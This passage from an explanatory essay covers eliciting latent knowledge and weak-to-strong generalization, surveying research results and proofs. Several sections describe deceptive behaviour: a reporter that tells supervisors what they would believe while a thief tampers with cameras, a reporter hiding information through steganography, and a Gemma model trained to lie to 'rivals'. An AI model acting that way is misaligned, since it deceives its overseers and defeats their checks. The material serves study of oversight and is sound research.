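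But the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imaginary predictor tracks every cell, while the people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use to reason about the objects grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

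The comparison therefore depends on how closely the model's concepts match human ones. A language model learned much of what it knows from human writing, so its dictionary is probably shorter than that of a predictor that represents the world as cells, but nobody has measured either length.

Christiano's 2021 essay gives a further reason to expect imitation. An AI that predicts events involving people already needs a model of people, and it can reuse that model to predict the supervisor's answers. The simulator then only has to look up the right part of the model, while the translator still needs its dictionary. This reason wouldn't apply to a network that predicts protein structures, which doesn't have to model people until someone fine-tunes it on human labels. By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had come to treat reuse as secondary, because a reporter can learn to model people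 on its own, so preventing it from reusing the predictor's model would not remove the simulator.

### Letting honest answers "pay for themselves"

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a way to cancel the advantage the simulator gets from reuse. It is easiest to follow in terms of bits, the yes-or-no choices needed to specify a model. Simpler models take fewer bits, and training is assumed to favour them.

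Suppose it takes N bits to specify the model's knowledge of the world, including how people behave. Using this knowledge to predict what a person would answer takes another 1,000 bits. Answering honestly takes another 10,000, because the model has to connect its own concepts to words. Imitating a person then takes 9,000 fewer bits than answering honestly.

Christiano's proposal gives the model two outputs, one honest and one that predicts the human answer, and specifies the model in two stages. The first stage contains both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the other half, but accepts only versions in which the two outputs agree on the training questions. The honest output already fixes what words mean, so requiring agreement determines much of how the people in the model use words. If that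 saves 10,000 bits, the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

which is exactly the cost of imitation alone. The honest output has paid for itself. This only produces a tie, and Christiano hoped to break it with extra examples in which a slower, more careful labelling process corrects the ordinary one.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay based on joint work with Christiano, describes several ways for a dishonest model to exploit the same saving. The rule that the two outputs must agree can impose any condition on the second stage, using only the bits needed to state that condition. A model could use it to require that one part of each training input be predictable from the rest. That would save many of the bits needed to describe the world, probably including many that agreement about language was supposed to save. The honest output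 could then no longer save as many bits as it takes to specify.

The essay's proposed remedy is to require agreement on all possible inputs instead of just the training data. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the rule has to exempt questions they wouldn't understand. A model can then fill in the missing half with people who understand nothing, whom the essay describes as having "rocks for brains". The rule never applies to them, so the honest output saves nothing. Another model might contain people who always avoid complicated situations. For example, if nobody in the model ever chooses to live for a million years, the model needn't specify how such a person would answer questions. The essay offers a partial fix for this last problem, but presents the other two as close to fatal for the versions of the proposal they affect.

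### Penalties on the way a reporter works

A regulariser is a term added to the loss, and it can depend on how a reporter arrives at its answers as well as on the answers. Christiano and colleagues looked for one that would always be lower for the translator. They rejected a method if they could describe any coherent case in which it failed, however unusual. Their counterexamples are therefore good evidence that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in practice.

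The Game of Life example is already a counterexample to penalizing complexity. Penalizing computation time works somewhat better, because the simulator has to reason through a human's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has done. But if the training questions are easy to reason about in human terms, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the others, since a cleverly chosen set of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

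"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers favouring reporters that use only the early parts of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first, and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The tampering settles that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is settled will finish sooner than the translator, and will say that the diamond is safe.

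Other proposals reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. If two worlds produce identical footage but only one contains a theft, the simulator must give the same answers in both, while the translator can give different ones. However, the Alignment Research Center notes that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would find consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary widely without being any more accurate.

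Many entrants to the contest therefore proposed rewarding variation only if it was useful. A second model would use the reporter's answers to reconstruct the predictor's state or predict future footage. A plain simulator's answers omit information that this model needs, so the translator should do better. The simplest way to cheat is to hide information in the wording of the answers, which is called steganography. Restricting the answers to a few fixed options and checking them for consistency makes this much harder. A reporter might still encode information in its answers to questions that the footage can't settle, such as whether anyone tampered with the camera. The Center thought this counterexample required a more pessimistic view of the world, and gave prizes to proposals that only a counterexample of this kind could defeat.

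The table gives four more proposals, the second from Christiano and colleagues and the rest from the contest.

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change sharply when the predictor's state changes slightly | If the state is a list of sentences, inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so the translator's answers change sharply too |
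| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | The reporter checks for its own predictor and answers nonsense if it finds another |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody could reconstruct the footage from it | The most compact summary may consist of what a person would believe |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may begin to represent the world in a completely new way, and simulating people may then be easier than extending the translator |

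Despite all these failures, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case. We can't predict from any of these arguments which reporter will usually result from training, so we need experiments to find out.

### What remains readable in a model that gives wrong answers

Training on wrong labels could leave a student's knowledge intact or destroy it. Mallen and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence on this with their "quirky" models. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The labels were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and followed a somewhat plausible but wrong rule if it contained "Bob". For instance, Bob's labels accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, and treat a region's most populous city as its capital.

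Very little of the knowledge was lost. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the true answers, and the probes separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's. In a more realistic test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that had learned Bob's answers.

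Probes on later layers were less reliable than those on middle layers, and their readings sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. The researchers also built an alarm that compares the probe readings from all layers with their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. With most probing methods, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.93 or more, even though it was trained without any of Bob's prompts. The alarm can warn a developer not to trust the model's answer, but it can't supply the right one.

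These models were an easier case than a student that learns only from a flawed supervisor, because training on Alice's prompts rewarded them for keeping the truth available. A student whose labels all come from the code reviewer has no such prompts. Most of the experiments also used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

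A probe can also appear to find knowledge that the model doesn't have. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a calculation more than 90% of the time, even though the model sometimes got it wrong. The model might have stored the right result and failed to output it, or the probe might have learned to do the arithmetic. The paper adopts an intermediate explanation, that the probe refines partial and noisy information about the result. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trains probes to tell a model fine-tuned on wrong answers from an honest version, but doesn't claim that the first model still knows the right answers.

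Other researchers have tried to extract knowledge that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activations. This is encouraging, although a secret word is much easier to check than a claim that no supervisor understands. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first one knows. The second persona presumably needs training examples with known answers. If so, the argument about translators and simulators applies to it too.

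The same argument applies to probes. On Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to test how badly such a probe can fail. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time.

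On the model's final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Chance is 0.5, so the probe ranked almost every case backwards, as it would if it had learned to detect the answer the game called for. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true bit, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

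At earlier layers, the probe trained only on allies often worked perfectly, much as the middle layers did for Mallen and colleagues. But a developer can't confirm this by testing the probe where the model is honest. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes for the same model were both 100% accurate on conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Telling them apart required true answers to the questions the model lied about, which a supervisor that knows less than the model can't provide.

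## What students do with their supervisor's errors: the experiments

Experimenters can get around the shortage of true answers by using questions they already know the answers to and a supervisor too weak to answer them well. Burns and colleagues did this in December 2023 with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They trained a small model on the true answers to half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. The baseline loss was plain cross-entropy, so a student that minimized it fully would report its label prediction q.

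The 22 language tasks consisted of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, a task used in training ChatGPT, it had to predict which of two replies a human rater had preferred. The "true answer" in that task is a person's judgement, so even the ceiling student learns to predict people's judgements. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) as a percentage.

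| Task | PGR with plain cross-entropy | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, so they weren't just copying them. But in chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

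### Signs of imitation

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by counting how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. With plain cross-entropy, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. A student that was always right would agree on only 70%, so this one must share some of the supervisor's errors. If it repeats 95% of the supervisor's right answers, it also repeats 45% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 83%, which is a PGR of 65% if the ceiling is 90%.

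High agreement doesn't prove that the student learned those mistakes from the labels, because both models may fail on the same hard questions. In this example, the ceiling student would also agree with the supervisor 80% of the time if it was wrong only on questions the supervisor also got wrong.

Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy, measured against the true answers, usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student hasn't seen any example twice by then, so it can't be memorising individual labels and must be learning something general about how the supervisor goes wrong.

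Burns and colleagues estimated the harm by picking the moment in training when the student best matched the true answers. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, and by about 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions. In reward modelling, the improvement was only about 5 points. Developers couldn't use this method, because it needs the true answers. The estimates may be slightly high, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

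Probes could still recover some of the lost accuracy from the student's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true answers were right 72% of the time on the original pretrained model, 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, and 82% after fine-tuning on true answers. The 78% was noticeably better than the accuracy of the weakly supervised student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the true answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student's output repeated some of the labels' errors.

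### Why larger students copy less

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data is limited.

Accuracy may rise while the student learns the task and fall once it begins to learn the supervisor's errors. Most labels are right, so the student can learn the task from them. A pretrained model needs few examples for this, since it can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. It needs many more to predict where the supervisor will be wrong, because a small model's errors seldom follow a rule that the student already represents.

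Accuracy fell most when the gap between student and supervisor was large, even if larger students copy less. A likely explanation is that a much stronger student usually gives up a right answer when it copies an error, while a student barely better than its supervisor would have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

Burns and colleagues say that with infinite training data, fitting the weak labels should result in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This is true for a supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question, but not for the mild supervisor in the code-review example, whose errors are random.

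The measured PGRs therefore depend on how many labels the students saw, as well as on the models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) works this out exactly for linear models, where the student switches between beating its teacher and doing worse at critical numbers of training examples. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, the student may beat its teacher in one range of sample sizes or in two separate ranges. So a good result on a small dataset is weak evidence that a developer with far more labels would also get one.

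### Same accuracy, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how predictable the supervisor's errors were. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. It did hardly any better than the supervisor. The researchers then trained the student on labels of the same accuracy, made by randomly flipping some of the true answers, and it did substantially better than those labels.

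Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

On the language tasks, the researchers varied which examples had errors while keeping the number of errors the same. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

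The most extreme test added a sentence to every prompt, giving the supervisor's verdict and asking for the student's own. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The student knew as much as before and could have ignored the extra sentence, but repeating the verdict was trivial to learn and gave a lower loss. The code reviewer's errors are probably closer to this case than to random flips, because a student that can recognise subtle bugs can predict most of those errors with one simple rule, that the reviewer marks programs with subtle bugs as clean.

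In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on maths problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A model that only matched those frequencies would give the right solution 50% of the probability. The table shows the share the right solution received when Krestnikov counted every wrong solution the error generator could produce. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

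| Wrong solutions in the training data | Share of probability on the right solution |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.3–50.7% |
| Errors that depend on a digit visible in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

Training gave the truth a modest advantage over random errors but none over the consistent rule. The last row is harder to interpret because the right solution still got more probability than the particular wrong solution used in training, and its low share may partly mean that these models learned the arithmetic less well. One consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, was an exception. It lost some probability to the truth, and Krestnikov couldn't explain why.

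Comparing the right solution with a single wrong one makes a model's preference for truth look much stronger than it is, and Krestnikov has withdrawn some earlier claims that rested on this comparison. If the wrong solution can take five forms, a model that matches frequencies gives 50% to the right solution and 10% to each wrong one. The right solution is then more likely than any single wrong one, although the model has no preference for truth. A student that outputs only its most likely answer will still be right whenever its supervisor's errors are scattered enough. It loses this protection if the errors all follow one rule. When 80% of the solutions followed one false rule, Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. The code reviewer, who mislabels 80% of buggy programs, is a similar case.

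Because these models had no earlier training, the experiment isolates the effect of the loss, which is small. The large gains on language tasks must come mostly from what the students learned in pretraining.

Mathematical analysis also shows that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analysed linear students trained with squared error. Such a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also constructed two worlds in which the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical, yet the student is better than the supervisor in one world and worse in the other. A developer would need some true answers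 to tell which world applied.

### Newer models and unfamiliar data

PGR is less informative for recent models, because many of them already do much better than their supervisors before fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained models from the OLMo2 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations. They mainly studied how to select reliable labels, but they also trained students on a random sample of weak labels. The table compares these students with the same models before training and after training on true answers. The PGR column applies Burns and colleagues' formula to the accuracies, and the last column gives the improvement from weak labels as a share of the improvement from true answers.

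| Student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained on weak labels | Trained on true answers | PGR | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 87% |

OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 83%, but it would have had 81% with no training, so the weak labels contributed almost nothing. They were much more useful to the Qwen3 models, which got most of the benefit of training on true answers from a supervisor that was wrong almost half the time. On competition maths, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a supervisor that solved only about 4% of the test problems. Qwen3-8B still improved from 18.9% to 26.0%, compared with 27.4% when it trained on true answers.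 It can't have learned much maths from such a supervisor, so the training probably brought out ability it already had.

Students also seem to gain more when they and their supervisors make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using a loss that also rewards the student's own confident answers. The more similar the two models' mistakes were beforehand, the less the student gained (correlation −0.85). Much of this correlation arose because similar models also tend to be close in accuracy, and it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for that.

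Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on true answers got right. The weakly supervised students answered 71.9% of these correctly. On the rest, more than a quarter, they gave the supervisor's wrong answer, despite a loss designed to prevent this. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, students could correct fewer errors when their supervisors are AIs instead of humans.

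Students fail most clearly when their supervisor works outside its experience. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. To reproduce this, they trained a supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another. In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a much stronger vision model called DINO. On ordinary photographs, the student beat its supervisor by about 12 percentage points, a PGR of 61%. On corrupted images, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of corruption tested.

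Results were much the same on three realistic image datasets where the location, hospital or time period had changed. Average PGR was 1.8%. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the supervisor was right 43.8% of the time and its student 46.8%, while the same student trained on true answers reached 94.8%. The student's features contained almost all the information it needed, but training on the supervisor's labels did little to make the student use it.

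Language models did better, with PGR ranging from 11% to 50% when Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models learned to judge the sentiment of product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers. But Jeon and colleagues note that the students had more training examples in the unfamiliar setting, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the shift.

### Two reasons for caution about future models

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiments and people supervising a superhuman model, and both could make the results too optimistic.

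Future models may be very good at predicting human judgement. The students in these experiments had never been trained to predict a small model's mistakes, but language models learn to predict people throughout pretraining, so they may need far fewer labels to learn a human supervisor's errors. The test with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt shows how badly plain cross-entropy can do when imitating the supervisor is easy.

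Some human errors could also be harder to predict, because different people label the same example differently and one person may change their mind from day to day. Students tend to filter out this random part of the error. How much this helps depends on how many errors people share, and experiments with small models as supervisors can't measure that. Burns and colleagues suggest checking by having people with the knowledge of eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

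The other difference is that pretraining text probably contains many of the right answers. Questions like those in the science dataset appear all over the internet, so a student may only have to recall what people have already written. Nobody will have written down what a superhuman model works out for itself, such as how a particular sequence of actions would deceive the camera in the diamond vault. Such knowledge may be harder to elicit.

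Pretraining affects whether a student can outperform its weak supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo models. Early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, and later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt transition. The paper also proves that when a simplified model starts close enough to the true solution, training on weak labels is guaranteed to bring it closer only while its distance from that solution is greater than φ/μ. Here φ is the supervisor's bias and μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. Accuracy therefore improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor. These results don't show whether pretraining helps because the model has seen the answers or because it has learned useful concepts.

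One experiment by Burns and colleagues separates the two. DINO learns from images without labels, so it had never been given the right category for a photograph. With AlexNet as its supervisor, it still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap, depending on the version. This is good evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge that nobody supplied as an answer. However, Jeon and colleagues used the same supervisor and one of the same students and recovered only 1.8% of the gap on unfamiliar images, so the method is far from reliable even for knowledge that the student clearly has.

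## When the student cannot fit the errors: misfit and its limits

A proper loss on the supervisor's labels is lowest when the student reports its label prediction q, but many students can't produce that report. For instance, developers often freeze a pretrained model's internal features and train only a last layer on top, so the student can output only weighted sums of those features. Training then settles on the available report with the lowest loss. Mathematicians call this a projection. The labels are a point in space, and training finds the nearest point in the region of reports the student can express.

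Suppose questions come in two equally common types that the student can't tell apart. In each type, the true answer is "yes" 80% of the time, so the right report is 0.8. The supervisor gives a soft label of 0.9 to one type and 0.5 to the other. The student has to give both types the same number, and the number that minimizes squared error against the labels is their average, 0.7.

| Average squared distance | Value |
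|---|---|
| From the labels to the truth (supervisor's error) | (0.1² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.05 |
| From the student's report to the truth (student's error) | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| From the student's report to the labels (misfit) | 0.2² = 0.04 |

The student was never trained on true answers, yet its error is 0.01, a fifth of its supervisor's 0.05. The improvement of 0.04 is exactly the misfit.

If the student becomes capable enough to tell the two types apart, it reports 0.9 and 0.5. The misfit then falls to zero, the student's error rises to 0.05, and the gain disappears.

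None of this contradicts the theory of scoring rules, because the student that reported 0.7 was still predicting the label. It reported the average label across the cases it could not tell apart.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version for squared error:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

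The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the reports the student can express form a convex set, which means that a blend of any two is also in the set. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition. Second, the set contains the truth. Third, training finds the lowest loss over all questions, not just over a sample. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, who can be wrong in any way.

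The proof is short. For each question, let p be the true probability (which is also the student's belief, if that belief is right), s the label and r the student's report. Averaging over questions,

avg (s − p)² = avg (r − p)² + avg (s − r)² + 2C, where C = avg (s − r)(r − p).

The first three terms are the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit, so it only remains to show that C can't be negative. Suppose the student moves its reports a small fraction t of the way from r towards p. Convexity makes the new reports available, and the misfit becomes

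avg (s − r)² + 2tC + t² avg (r − p)².

C cannot be negative, because then a small enough step from r toward p would lower the misfit, and r already has the lowest misfit of any available report. This is Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at r is a right angle or wider. When the student can express every weighted sum of its features, it can also step away from p, so C is exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit.

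Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for a student that can get close to the truth but not match it, and that sees a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student's best available report gets closer to the truth and as the number of labels grows.

In their simulations, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. The match was rougher when a language model for chemistry learned to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, from the labels of much smaller models. They then used the theorem to choose among students trained by different supervisors, picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. This picked the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when another had 3.84. Some of the values were negative, which an error cannot be, so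 the extra terms were not negligible. The rule also needs some true answers to calculate the supervisor's error.

A large misfit doesn't by itself show that the student has improved on its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one. A developer who sees only the labels and the student's reports can't tell whether the misfit reflects a gain or a loss.

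### Errors the student can express

The size of the misfit also can't be used to tell which errors the student will correct. In this example, three types of question are equally common, with true probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the student's three reports must lie on a straight line. The table compares two supervisors with the same average error, about 0.02.

| | Labels | Student's reports | Student's error |
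|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with zigzag errors | 0.30, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0 |
| Supervisor who pulls everything towards 0.5 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.02 |

The student corrects all of the first supervisor's errors, because no straight line can fit them, but none of the second's. The second row uses the mild supervisor's average labels from the code-review example.

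The original code reviewer is no easier to correct. With that reviewer's error rates, the label prediction is q = 0.05 + 0.15p, which is a weighted average of the truth (15%) and a constant report of about 0.059 (85%). Any convex set that contains the truth and the constant reports therefore contains q as well. The same is true for any supervisor with fixed error rates who flags buggy programs more often than clean ones. So a student that meets the theorem's assumptions and can also give the same answer to every question can imitate this kind of supervisor perfectly.

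Hard labels can hide this, because the student still shows a gain under the theorem. For programs with p = 0.9, the average squared distance between the reviewer's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth is 0.66. A student that reports q = 0.185 has an error of 0.51 and a misfit of 0.15, which add up to 0.66. The student's gain comes from averaging out the unpredictable variation in the verdicts, and the blind spot remains.

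### The log loss and the order of its arguments

Developers mostly train language models with the log loss, so it matters whether the theorem still holds for that loss. The relevant distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(a‖b) is the extra log loss from reporting b when the probability is a, so the order of a and b matters.

Ordinary training on soft labels minimizes KL(s‖r), with the label first. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the misfit theorem to all Bregman divergences, the family of tangent gaps that includes both squared error and KL. For KL, averaging over questions, their result is

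KL(p‖r) ≤ KL(p‖s) − KL(r‖s).

The left side is the student's extra log loss on the true answers, which a developer would want to reduce. But the guarantee holds only if training minimizes KL(r‖s), with the student's report first. The proof requires the distance from truth to label to be at least the distance from truth to the student's report plus the distance from that report to the label. The second of these distances is KL(r‖s), and the small-step argument works only if r minimizes it. Ordinary training reduces KL(s‖r) instead.

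In the two-type example, minimizing KL(s‖r) averages the labels' probabilities and gives 0.7, as before. Minimizing the reverse KL, KL(r‖s), averages their log-odds instead. The labels 0.9 and 0.5 have odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, whose geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the student reports 0.75.

| Nats per question | Ordinary KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student's report | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Supervisor's error, KL(p‖s) | 0.119 | 0.119 |
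| Student's error, KL(p‖r) | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Gain | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| Misfit that training minimized | 0.102 | 0.112 |

The gain equals the misfit with reverse KL but is smaller than the misfit with ordinary KL. Reverse KL doesn't always produce the report closer to the truth. If the true probability had been 0.6, the report of 0.7 from ordinary KL would have been closer.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves misfit inequalities in both directions. The inequality that matches ordinary training limits KL(r‖p), the student's error measured in the reverse direction. This guarantee is less useful because KL(r‖p) is infinite whenever the true answer is certain and the student leaves any doubt.

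A standard classifier also violates the convexity assumption. Its last layer uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability, and the average of two such curves is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student k last layers and average their outputs. This adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

They tried it with k = 100 and GPT-2 as the supervisor of its three larger versions, on four language datasets. Every student had a lower loss on the true answers than its supervisor. Larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. The gain over the supervisor was smaller than the misfit, apparently because even the best available student couldn't match the true answers. When the researchers replaced the true answers with the best student's predictions, the gain and the misfit were much closer.

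### Reverse KL in practice

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved much the same theorem and tested reverse KL more directly. They trained students to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, for harmlessness in one dataset and helpfulness in the other. Each student made one pass through 4,000 examples labelled by the supervisor. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student. Reverse cross-entropy, a similar loss that is linear in the student's report, did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. Results were similar with Pythia models of up to a billion parameters.

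Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage to how each loss treats a label that spreads its probability over several answers. Ordinary KL heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to an answer that has appreciable probability in the label, so the student has to cover all such answers. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the label's most probable answer and ignore the rest, which are unreliable. This explanation is reasonable when there are many possible answers, but less convincing for these experiments, where there were only two answers and the student reported a single number.

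Later results were more mixed. Xu and colleagues compared the two cross-entropies using GPT-2 and Qwen models, again on helpfulness and harmlessness. Reverse cross-entropy did better in all six helpfulness comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, but worse in five of the six harmlessness comparisons, by up to 1.1 points. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify a supervisor's errors when the labels are very noisy, and their theorem assumes that the set of reports a model can give is convex, which may not be true of large models.

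If the student can express any report and can predict the soft label exactly, reverse KL rewards it for repeating that label, just as forward KL does, because KL(r‖s) and KL(s‖r) are both zero when r = s and positive otherwise. The two losses reward different reports only when the label varies for reasons the student can't see, because they average the labels differently. With the code reviewer's well-calibrated soft labels, for example, switching to reverse KL only changes the student's reports from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.53 and 0.48.

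### Errors that bring other mistakes with them

A student may also fail to copy an error because copying it would worsen its answers on similar inputs. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with film reviews. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it uses "horrible" more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly and learns nothing else. A student that works from a pretrained model's summary of a review's meaning can't reproduce the rule so easily, because if it calls a favourable review negative for containing "horrible", it will tend to do the same to paraphrases of that review, many of which the rule labels correctly.

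Their theorem makes this precise for examples that share the same true answer. Let α be the share that the supervisor labels wrongly. Let c measure "expansion", which here means roughly how reliably a large set of correctly labelled examples has close neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × share of fragile examples.

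An example is fragile if the student answers it differently from one of its neighbours, such as a paraphrase. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates a few such neighbours. A student that copies every label never disagrees with them, so the first term is zero. But it must answer wrongly labelled reviews differently from their correctly labelled paraphrases, which makes many examples fragile and the last term large. A student can keep all three terms small only if it gives similar examples the same answer and overrides some of the labels.

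Lang and colleagues checked this on IMDb film reviews, using a language model to generate paraphrases. The figures are the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews that use one word more than the other | Expansion c | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
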